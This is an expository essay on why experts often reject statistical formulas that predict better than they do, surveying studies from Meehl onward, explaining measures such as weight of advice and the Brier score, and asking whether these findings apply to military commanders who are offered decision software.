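# Why experts reject better algorithms, and whether the findings apply to military commanders

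## Expert judgement, formulas and the question about commanders

Psychologists, physicians, parole boards and admissions committees all have to predict how the people they assess will fare. They can use their own judgement, based on the file and the interview, or they can put the facts into a formula. Since the 1920s researchers have tried both methods on the same cases, and the formula has usually done as well as the trained expert or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, looked back on 66 years of such findings and observed that most professionals still predicted by subjective judgement. Cost does not seem to explain this, since Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost the taxpayer at least twelve times as much as having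 a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Commanders face a similar choice when they can use software to identify a target or rank their plans. They may reject good advice, as the clinicians did, but they may also be right to reject the software's advice, because rejecting an algorithm is a mistake only where someone has shown that it does the task better. In this literature, "algorithm" means any fixed procedure for getting from data to a forecast or a decision, including a table that a clerk reads with a ruler.

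### Meehl's question

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the book's central question roughly as whether actuarial rules or clinical judgements predict the future more accurately, given a decision with a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data.

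The question concerns only how the data are combined. Meehl separated this from how they are collected because his critics kept confusing the two. A psychologist who looks over a profile of test scores and forms an impression is combining numerical data informally. A clerk can also enter an interviewer's subjective impression into an equation as a rating. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale for predicting which schizophrenic patients would benefit from electroshock. Most of its 30 items were psychiatrists' interpretations, including whether the patient's character was more "anal" than "oral", but adding them up was mechanical. A formula can therefore depend on experts for nearly all its inputs and replace their judgement only in the final step of weighing them.

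*Clinical judgement* means combining the facts of a case informally, in the expert's head. A colonel with an intelligence summary does this as much as a psychiatrist with case notes. A *mechanical rule* is any fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same data. An *actuarial* (or statistical) *method* is a mechanical rule whose outputs are based on recorded past frequencies, such as the share of earlier parolees with a similar record who offended again. Many mechanical rules don't use statistics. Recht's example is the income threshold for a tax credit, and a military example would be a standing order against firing within a set distance of a hospital. Such an order makes no predictions, so its accuracy can't be compared with an officer's. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs counts as actuarial. A chatbot that may answer the same question differently on two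 occasions does not fit the definition of a mechanical rule well, and it would be rash to assume that it shares the track record of regression equations.

Clinicians often answered Meehl that they used both methods and saw no conflict. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where experience and statistics both supply ideas, but not for a single decision on which the methods disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee predicts from the same facts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit him and turn him away. In most fields the two methods disagree in a sizeable share of cases, and in each of those someone has to choose between them.

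Recht gives a short argument for why the actuarial side does so well on these terms. Sort the cases into groups with identical recorded data, and let *q* be the share of a group in which the event happened. A method that uses only those data has to give everyone in the group the same forecast, *p*. If the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the average penalty in the group is

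*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 70 of 100 parolees with a certain record kept out of trouble, no single forecast for that group beats 0.7. An expert can match that figure, but can beat it only by knowing something that is not in the data.

The argument holds only if the outcomes are few and recordable, the data are machine-readable, and everyone accepts scoring by the average over many cases. The future must also resemble the past, because the actuary doesn't know *q* for future cases and has to estimate it from past ones. Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" because agreeing to score by averages more or less settles who wins.

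Meehl was cautious about generalising from his evidence. In a passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 usable studies and pointed out that all but one predicted essentially the same few outcomes: success in training or schooling, return to crime, and recovery from a major psychosis. He wanted further work to establish which method was better in which kinds of situation.

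### Advice that is right or wrong, followed or rejected

Meehl's contest has two separate competitors. In practice the expert usually sees the algorithm's answer and then decides, which gives four possible results.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User followed it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance; *automation bias* if the user could have known |
| **User rejected it** | Under-reliance; *algorithm aversion* if the algorithm is also the more accurate source | Correct override |

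*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting or discounting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative chosen. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*, and their definition covers only cases where the algorithm is superior. The neutral term *override* means an expert's decision to replace the algorithm's answer with another, for good or bad reasons.

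*Automation bias* is the opposite failure, in which people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and they could have known it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a variant in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In older work on automation, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 called under-reliance "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse". Both terms appear often in studies of pilots and soldiers.

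Algorithm appreciation does not fit any cell in the table either. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) use the term for giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. This compares responses to two labels, regardless of whether the advice is good, so someone can show algorithm appreciation and still give an excellent algorithm too little weight.

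Most of the confusion arises in the bottom row of the table, because a count of rejections looks like a measure of aversion. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a yes-or-no task in which an AI is right in two cases out of three and a user follows it in two cases out of three. The rejection rate is one in three whichever recommendation the user rejects, but the pair get all three cases right if that recommendation was wrong and only one right if it was correct.

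*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same mixture in a real experiment. Participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice. The study's other figures imply that the advice was correct in about three-quarters of trials. Participants therefore rejected a little over a quarter of the correct advice and around two-fifths of the incorrect advice, which means they could distinguish the two, but only slightly.

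Even a full count of this kind does not settle whether someone was wrong to reject an algorithm, because it grades each decision by how the case came out. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time and an officer 70% of the time, both from the same picture. If the officer overrules the program and happens to be right, the table records a correct override, but a habit of overruling it would reduce accuracy over a hundred vehicles. If the percentages were reversed, an officer who always ignored the program would be acting sensibly, even in the cases where the program was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls assessment by results "outcome-graded" and argues for a "strategy-graded" assessment, based on whether the person deferred to whichever party could be expected to do better. Aversion is strictly a failure of strategy, so establishing it requires knowing how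 accurate the algorithm and the person each are on the same task, which a log of overrides does not show.

Expected accuracy can also change from case to case, because the user may know something that the algorithm does not take into account. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should lower the forecast to nearly zero. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include, and overriding the formula in such a case is not a mistake. Meehl accepted that experts might be good at spotting these facts, but he insisted that someone keep score whenever they claimed to have spotted one.

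The top row can also mislead because a user who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own. Measuring this requires recording the person's first answer before the advice appears. Many experiments ask for that answer, but hospitals seldom have it on file, and there is little reason to think that headquarters do.

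### Weight of advice

Many judgements are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards advice. Imagine an analyst who estimates that the enemy has 100 vehicles in a valley, sees a model's figure of 160, and settles on 115. Experimenters describe the movement with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

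For the analyst this is (115 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 15/60 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Logg and colleagues reset the occasional value outside that range to the nearest limit. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

A weight of 0.25 is too low by one common benchmark. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research on advice from a single person picked at random, which found that the receiver should generally average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice, which makes their estimates less accurate. Because people discount each other's advice too, a low weight on an algorithm's estimate may reflect only attachment to their own first estimate. This is why Logg and colleagues gave identical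 advice under two labels and compared the weights.

The benchmark of one half assumes that adviser and advised are equally good. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight on the advice is

*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s*² is the average squared error of the person's own estimates and *a*² that of the advice. Equal errors give 0.5. If the model's squared error is a third of the analyst's, the analyst should move three-quarters of the way, and 0.25 is far too timid. If it is three times the analyst's, 0.25 is exactly right. Experimenters who use trained professionals often do not know both quantities, and Logg and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much weight a single expert ought to get.

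### What commanders decide

Commanders, or staff they answer for, identify targets, for example by deciding whether a shape on a screen is a missile launcher or a lorry. They choose a course of action, such as which of two roads to advance along and when. They also judge an enemy's intentions, such as whether troops gathering across a border are there to exercise or to invade. Target identification looks most like Meehl's problem, because there are few possible answers and the right one sometimes becomes known later. Even there, a single figure for reliance on the algorithm can mislead. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that when a system sorts friend from enemy, acting on the signal "friendly" differs from acting on "unknown", since an unknown soldier may or may not be a friend. A choice between two roads is harder to score, because nobody learns what would have happened on the other one.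 Questions about intentions have few possible answers, but there are also few comparable past cases, and the enemy may be trying to deceive the algorithm.

Two findings from clinics and laboratories might apply to military command, but nobody has tested either there. The first is that formulas predict more accurately than experts. Grove and Meehl dealt with a similar but smaller problem when clinicians objected that a formula from elsewhere might not suit their own patients. They replied that if a formula predicts 20% more accurately than clinicians in several studies, a loss of 10% in a new clinic is unlikely to wipe out its lead, unless there is a positive reason to think the new patients are extremely unlike the old. A clinic that doubted this could also check by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This is a good answer for clinics, but it would serve a commander only if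 the new theatre and enemy resembled those behind the algorithm's data, and if somebody had a few hundred scored decisions of the same kind.

The other finding is that experts reject the formula anyway. It applies to commanders only if they resemble the experts studied in how much they know about the task, whether they see the algorithm make mistakes, how long they have to decide, and who takes the blame. There is little laboratory evidence on people who know the task well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them used novices. The paper also separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and notes that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. An officer under orders to use a system could easily be in that position. Even if officers reject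 algorithms as readily as physicians do, their refusal is not evidence of aversion in tasks where no one has shown the algorithm to be better.

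## Accuracy comparisons between experts and formulas

Showing that an expert was mistaken to reject a formula requires evidence that the formula predicts better. Almost all such evidence comes from prisons, colleges, clinics and personnel offices. The basic study design has hardly changed in a century. Researchers obtain one forecast from experts and another from a formula, then check which was closer to the actual outcome.

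### The early studies

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict for the Illinois parole board which prisoners would reoffend after release. He took 21 facts about each man, including his age, offence, record and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Experts had decided beforehand which facts counted as favourable. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

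Prison psychiatrists had assessed the same men. In Recht's figures, one psychiatrist was correct for 85% of the men he expected to succeed and 30% of those he expected to fail, and a second was correct for 80% and 51%. Burgess's count, with ten favourable facts as the pass mark, was correct for 86% and 51%. It equalled the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and neither matched it on both. In Grove and Meehl's slightly different account, the psychiatrists did a little better than the count on successes and much worse on failures. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share of the men undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone. This makes the comparison less clear, because forecasters who can skip hard cases ought to look more accurate on the rest.

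In Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study, the experts had a much larger advantage in information. Counsellors predicted the grades of college freshmen, and Sarbin compared their predictions with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, several more test scores, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, a preliminary interviewer's notes and an eight-page form about the student's siblings, hobbies and whether there was a quiet place to study, among other things. They then interviewed the student themselves. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) lists the correlations between predictions and grades. A correlation of 0 would mean the two were unrelated, and 1 would mean they lined up perfectly. In one group the equation reached 0.70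 and the counsellors 0.69. In the other it reached 0.45 and the counsellors 0.35. These results match those Grove and Meehl report for the women and the men, respectively.

Among these studies, Wittman's 1941 scale for electroshock patients, which consisted mostly of psychiatrists' own interpretations, had the widest margin over the experts. Wittman sorted 343 patients by outcome into five grades, from full remission to no improvement. The scale had correctly placed 90% of those who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. Across all five grades, the scale was correct for about 81% of patients and the staff for about 45%. The scale's weights came from a reading of earlier studies, so they were not tuned to these patients. The staff judged the outcomes at a meeting, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier opinions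 influenced those judgments, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists shows most clearly that experts lose accuracy when they combine their observations into an overall judgment. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how the pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which had until then been untreatable and fatal. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patient lived. A formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest relation to survival, so the ratings did contain useful information.

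A formula can outperform experts and still predict poorly. In a Pennsylvania study from the late 1970s, interviewers for the parole board rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of further crime, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what happened over the next year. A formula with three items (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Dawes and colleagues put the maximum correlation for most of these prediction problems at 0.3 or 0.4. An expert who works alongside such a formula will often see it make wrong predictions.

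### Counting the studies

The largest count of comparisons between experts and formulas is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000. Grove and Meehl had summarised it four years earlier. It covered every English-language study the team could find since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour by both methods and reported the accuracy of each. These 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons. The experts ranged from people with perhaps a high-school education to medical subspecialists, and the formulas ranged from a cut-off on one variable to early pattern-recognition programs.

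To compare such different studies, the team converted hit rates and correlations into a common unit and took the median difference within each study as its result. A study counted as a win for one side only if the difference was at least 0.1 units, which corresponds to hit rates of 60% against 50% or correlations of 0.57 against 0.50. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinician won in 8, and 64 were near ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and they won substantially in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the details of the analysis.

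Grove and Meehl would also choose the formula in near ties because it is cheaper. This is a sound argument about budgets, but it has no bearing on algorithm aversion, which requires that the rejected algorithm be more accurate. In nearly half of these studies, an expert who ignored the formula would have lost little or no accuracy, so the most quoted result in this literature supports a charge of aversion in about half the tasks it covers.

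Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached much the same result in 2006. Of the 48 comparisons Recht reports from their meta-analysis, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured the clinician.

Clinicians did better than the formula in eight of the 136 studies in the larger count, but these results are hard to interpret. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a kind of task or a profession in which judgement did better, but the eight studies had nothing obvious in common. They attributed the eight results to chance, aided by the clinicians' extra information. In most of the 136 studies the clinician had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinician. This imbalance makes the formula's wins more convincing, but a clinician's win could come from better judgement or from the additional information.

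Dawes and colleagues found some exceptions in medicine that fit the second explanation. In a 1989 study, a critical-care physician predicted the outcomes of intensive-care patients better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiology and chronic illness. The physician had taken the patients' histories and examined them, and may have noticed things the score didn't include. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than physicians did. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, proposes more generally that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it.

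More often, though, the additional information did not help the experts. In 1971, Robyn Dawes found that a formula based on grades and test scores could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom Oregon's psychology department considered and rejected, without excluding anyone it accepted. The following year he tested his colleagues on the admissions committee. He told them they would see only applicants who passed this screen, then included some who had failed it but seemed to have a particular strength that their grades and test scores did not reflect. No one noticed, and no one rated any of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. Every low scorer with a special strength was competing with a higher scorer who had a comparable one.

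Grove and Meehl found that neither years in the job nor years of schooling made any real difference to how well experts did against the formula. In a small 2025 study, *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists with an average of 15 years' practice and residents with four were equally accurate at predicting which patients would recover.

### Employees, students and sailors

Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. These samples are useful because the experts knew the jobs and organisations in question and had extensive information on the candidates, often more than the formula used. The average correlations between prediction and outcome were as follows.

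| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. Its lead on the other outcomes is less certain. A formula fitted to one group of people does somewhat worse on the next, and under the strictest correction for this, the formula lost its lead on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind the experts on any. Experts did better in some individual studies. In one from 1964, faculty members' ratings of 38 students correlated 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

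The largest military comparison in this collection is a United States Navy study of 3,246 people, published in a 1947 volume. Ability tests correlated 0.50 with school results, while predictions by interviewers who had the test scores and also spoke to the men correlated 0.41. Dawes and colleagues cite a chapter of the same volume, on enlisted men in the Navy's elementary schools, as their example of military training, and report a result in the same direction. Grove and Meehl include adjustment to military life among the outcomes their studies predicted, and mention candidates for pilot training as people who require this kind of prediction, but they give no separate figures for either.

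Research comparing experts with formulas has included the armed forces since the 1940s, in their role as employers and schools. The Navy's interviewers predicted how well recruits would do in a graded course that thousands had already taken. The results are good evidence that formulas can beat officers at selecting people, but hardly any evidence about predicting what an enemy will do.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

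Much of the older evidence, at least on crime, is of poor quality. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two-thirds of the studies in earlier reviews of structured risk assessment dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many of the studies had not recorded anybody's judgement of risk and used a legal or administrative decision instead. That is a doubtful substitute, because a board may refuse parole for reasons other than the chance of a new offence.

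*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly severe test of the old finding. The researchers registered their methods in advance and included only studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgement. They found 31 such studies, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgement did. The advantage remained after they adjusted for risk of bias, and it held across different populations and settings.

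*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, accepts that the algorithms have meaningful predictive power but regards the evidence on their performance as more limited than people sometimes assume. It also distinguishes predicting reoffending reasonably well from predicting it better than judges do. Only the comparison with judges bears on whether a judge who ignores the algorithm is making a mistake.

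Recent medical studies have replaced the regression equations with machine learning, and their results are as mixed as the older ones. *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026) compared predictions of which very premature or small infants would fail to grow properly after birth. The clinicians' median score was 52 out of 100 and their best was 60, while the model scored 79. In the psychosis study, the model did no better than the psychiatrists at predicting whether symptoms would go into remission. Given one patient who recovered and one who did not, the psychiatrists assigned the higher probability of remission to the one who recovered 58% of the time and the model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer methods evidently do not guarantee an advantage over experts, so researchers have to check each task separately.

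### Consistency and weights

Kuncel and colleagues explain the formula's advantage with the lens model, a scheme that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An expert sees a number of cues, such as test scores and an interview, and forms a judgement. A researcher can use regression to find the formula that best reproduces the expert's judgements from the cues, and separately the formula that best predicts the outcome from the same cues. Three correlations then matter:

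- *R*ₑ, between the outcome and the formula for the outcome, measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- *R*ₛ, between the expert's judgements and the formula for the expert, measures how consistently the expert uses the cues.
- *G*, between the two formulas, measures how well the expert has chosen the weights.

If the expert's departures from his own formula contain no useful insight, the correlation between his judgements and the outcome is

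*G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

Suppose *R*ₑ is 0.5, *G* is 0.9 and *R*ₛ is 0.7. The expert's accuracy is about 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the best formula. Most of the loss comes from inconsistency. The expert knows fairly well what matters, but gives a weak interview more weight on some days than on others.

This leads to an odd result, which Lewis Goldberg published in 1970, that a formula imitating an expert can be more accurate than the expert. The formula gives each factor the same weight as the expert does, even when that weight is mistaken, but it applies the weights the same way every time, so *R*ₛ drops out and accuracy rises to *G* × *R*ₑ, or 0.45 in the example. Models of judges have consistently outperformed the judges they imitate. This could not happen if the judges' departures from the formula were mostly well-founded exceptions. The full equation has a further term for such insight,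 which is typically zero or very small, according to a 2008 review that Kuncel and colleagues cite.

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that a linear formula, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, makes similar predictions with different weights so long as each weight has the right sign. Suppose two cues on the same scale correlate 0.5 with each other, as test scores and grades might. If the ideal formula counts the first cue twice as heavily as the second, a formula that counts them equally will still correlate 0.98 with it, so people who score high on one will tend to score high on the other. This is why Burgess could do so well by counting. Weights fitted to data still have some advantage, and Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums did less well than weighted ones, but a personnel office with few records can begin with weights that its own experts suggest.

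Crude formulas work because the cues mostly agree and none has to offset another. Someone must also know, from experts or past cases, whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. This knowledge is easy to overlook when the finished formula looks simple.

### The best forecast for identical cases

Recht's argument, in which he sorts cases into groups with identical data, reaches the same conclusion about consistency from another direction. Multiplying out his average penalty for forecasting *p* in a group where the event happens at rate *q*, which forecasters call the expected Brier score, gives

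*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is the same for every forecaster who has only these data. The second is the cost of missing the group's rate.

If 70% of a group of men succeed on parole, someone who always forecasts 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Suppose a parole officer also knows the 70% rate but reads one file as promising and the next as worrying, so he forecasts 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. If his impressions are unrelated to the outcomes, both forecasts have an expected score of 0.25. His forecasts still average 0.7, so the variation alone makes his expected score 0.04 worse.

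The expert's impressions may have some value, in which case the men he rates at 0.9 will succeed more often than the men he rates at 0.5. If their success rates are 80% and 60%, his score equals the constant forecast's, and if the rates are further apart, he beats it. If the rates are 90% and 50%, his score is 0.17. An expert can therefore believe the gap between the two groups is twice as large as it is and still match the constant forecast, which makes the poor performance of experts in the actual studies more striking.

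In the psychosis study, the psychiatrists and the model both predicted symptomatic remission less accurately than a constant forecast of 0.5 would have. Each averaged a Brier score of 0.28, where lower is better, while forecasting 0.5 for every patient scores 0.25 whatever happens. Choosing between the psychiatrists and the model by accuracy would therefore have been pointless.

Recht's proof holds for any scoring rule fixed in advance, not just the Brier score. The best forecast for a group depends only on the rule and the group's outcome rate. If a forecaster gets a point for each correct yes or no, the best policy in the 0.7 group is to say yes every time, which is right in 70% of cases. Saying yes in a random 70% of cases, which may feel more realistic, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

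### Recht's three conditions

Recht takes the three conditions of his proof (few outcomes, machine-readable data and scoring by averages) from Meehl. He argues that these conditions rig the comparison because of what he calls *metrical determinism*, the idea that choosing the measure determines which procedure wins.

The charge is partly right. Meehl himself considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and nobody can tabulate outcome rates for a question such as what is troubling a patient. A physician or a trial judge may also weigh benefits that the score omits, and the person being judged or treated cares more about their own case than about the average.

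The proof covers only forecasters who use the same data. In most of the studies the clinicians had more data than the formulas, so they could have outperformed them without contradicting the proof. The formulas were also often far from the ideal that the proof describes. Burgess, for example, counted favourable facts instead of looking up the true rate for each combination. The definition of the contest therefore cannot explain why a two-variable equation did as well as or better than counsellors who had interviewed the students, which was an empirical finding about the counsellors.

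The condition about averages relates to an old dispute. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that a delinquent from a group with an 80% rate of reoffending does not himself have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to objections of this kind that if every patient were unique, a doctor would have no grounds for treatment either, because clinical experience also consists of what happened to other patients. Hill's argument is stronger when there are similar past cases. In a truly new kind of case, neither the clinician nor the actuary has past cases to base a prediction on, and such cases may well be more common in command decisions than in parole hearings.

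The condition about readable data is less strict than it was in Meehl's day. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven large language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate the risk of rearrest. They compared the results with those of a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases, each described by 91 variables from administrative records. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted better than the conventional model without being trained on arrest outcomes for the task. The reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions.

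This extends what an algorithm can use to material close to what a parole commissioner hears. It is less informative about the old question of how best to combine a fixed set of facts, because the transcripts and the administrative variables contained different facts. The comparison was also between two algorithms, so whether GPT-5 would beat the commissioners remains open, though the actuarial model it outperformed belongs to a family with a good record against them.

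### Holt's defence and other objections

Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist, defended his profession against Meehl from the 1950s to the 1980s. His main complaint, set out in 1958, was that the studies compared formulas at their best with clinicians at their worst. The formula's builder had usually studied the outcome, chosen relevant predictors and tested them on earlier cases. The clinician often had to predict something he had never studied, from material he had not chosen. Holt called this naive clinical prediction. He wanted a trial of sophisticated clinical prediction, in which the clinician would prepare as thoroughly as the statistician and then make the final judgement.

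This criticism was fair to some early studies, but later ones answer much of it. The assessors in Kuncel and colleagues' studies knew the jobs they were predicting for, and Einhorn's pathologists chose the nine features themselves. Holt was right that a good clinician gathers information no test supplies, and his opponents agree. They reply that the clinician should record what he has noticed as a rating and let the formula weigh it. Dawes and colleagues would include even an interviewer's overall liking for a candidate, because once it is in the formula anyone can check whether it predicts anything.

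Other critics have found faults in particular studies. When clinicians predict that a patient on a psychiatric ward will become violent, the staff take precautions, which may prevent the violence and make the prediction look wrong. In the Pennsylvania study, researchers could follow only the men whom the board had released, 84.7% of those it decided on. The interviewers might have judged the other 15% correctly, but the researchers had no way to check.

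Dawes and colleagues answer that critics have to invent a new explanation for each study, when all the studies favour formulas. This is a persuasive defence of the general finding, since so many unrelated flaws are unlikely to bias the results in the same direction, but it is a weaker defence of any single formula. Showing that a certain parole officer was wrong to reject a certain score requires a comparison without these faults, and such comparisons are hard to find in fields where forecasts routinely change what happens next.

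### Formulas that go out of date

A formula is based on past cases, so it may become less accurate as the world changes. Recht considers this the most worrying practical weakness of formulas. Technology companies call the problem staleness and constantly retrain their prediction systems to limit it. Medicine is less careful, and its risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

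Kuncel and colleagues, writing about hiring, think the danger is exaggerated because the components of a manager's job have stayed much the same over several decades. A linear formula also still works when the importance of its cues changes, for the reason Dawes and Corrigan gave. It fails badly only if a cue that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one, and Kuncel and colleagues know of no case where that has happened. If it did, they would have the expert change the weights and keep using the formula.

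Dawes and colleagues add that people can use a formula's errors to improve it more systematically than most clinicians learn from their own, since few therapists ever check their predictions against their clients' later lives. They cite the statistician Donald Rubin, who predicted students' grades at 82 law schools over three years from test scores and undergraduate marks. Weights recalculated each year for a single school varied widely. Rubin moved each school's weights partway towards the average for all schools. For new students, these adjusted weights generally predicted grades better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights for all schools.

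Law schools are a favourable case for formulas because every student receives marks within a year, the schools resemble one another, and applicants have nothing to gain from making good grades a sign of failure. Where outcomes arrive late or never, nobody can tell that a formula has become less accurate, let alone correct it. A formula may then be more accurate than the expert when it is validated but less accurate ten years later, and an expert who starts to overrule it could be right to do so without being able to prove it.

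## Studies of experts who may overrule a formula

An expert who sees the formula's answer before deciding ought to do better than the formula alone, because he can overrule it when he knows something it leaves out and accept its answer otherwise. Whether he does better depends on how well he chooses when to overrule it.

### The broken-leg argument

The best argument for letting experts overrule a formula is Meehl's own example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Nobody could have included the injury in the formula, because a formula's weights come from past cases and the professor has hardly ever broken a leg.

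The example is persuasive partly because a broken leg is close to conclusive. Before the accident, the odds are 9 to 1 that he goes. A new fact makes staying home more likely only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays in as on the Fridays he goes out, and a broken leg easily meets that condition. Suppose instead that a colleague notices he looks tired, and that he is tired twice as often on the Fridays he stays in. The odds fall to 9 to 2, which still leaves an 82% chance that he goes. The colleague would be wrong to overrule the formula, even though tiredness does matter. If the formula had given only a 60% chance, the same observation would have justified overruling it.

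Experts can seldom put a number on such evidence, so they have to judge whether a fact is more like a broken leg or a tired face. Meehl therefore wanted someone to track how often they were right. In practice, the expert would record each override before the outcome was known, and someone would later count the correct ones. People who claim to know the formula's exceptions would then have to pass a test on new cases before anyone trusted them, as the formula did.

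### Experts who were given the rule

Lewis Goldberg ran an early test of this kind. His judges read profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, and decided whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg had found a simple rule for the same decision, which adds three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracts two others and compares the result with a cut-off. The rule classified 70% of patients correctly, while the average judge working without it classified 62% correctly. When Goldberg then gave judges the rule and let them use it as they liked, every one of them did worse than they would have by always following it.

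*Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984) describes a similar study, using a formula based on two measures of intellectual decline. Leli and Filskov had reported in 1979 that the formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. In the 1984 study, experienced clinicians and trainees looked at intelligence-test records from 12 people with brain damage and 12 without, and judged which showed decline caused by damage. The experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time without the formula's results and 75% of the time with them.

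The formula improved these clinicians' results by 17 points, and copying it would have added another 8. A hospital that compared only its clinicians' results before and after introducing the formula would see the 17-point gain but not the 8 points they missed. The study covered only 24 records, however, so the 8-point difference amounts to two patients.

Knowing more about a subject may make people less likely to use a rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick past winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award. They told everyone, correctly, that the candidate whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball were more likely to remember who had won, but they did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they applied the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer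 than the 14 correct answers that the rule would have given them.

Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested letting experts overrule a formula in only a few settings. The clinical studies were also poorly suited to testing whether experts can spot "broken legs", the unusual facts that a formula leaves out. Goldberg's judges had the same questionnaire profiles as the rule, and Leli and Filskov's clinicians had only test records, so neither group could learn anything from meeting the patients. The results are good evidence that experts do not improve a rule by rereading much the same data. Testing whether outside knowledge helps would require cases in which the experts have it.

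### The arithmetic of overriding

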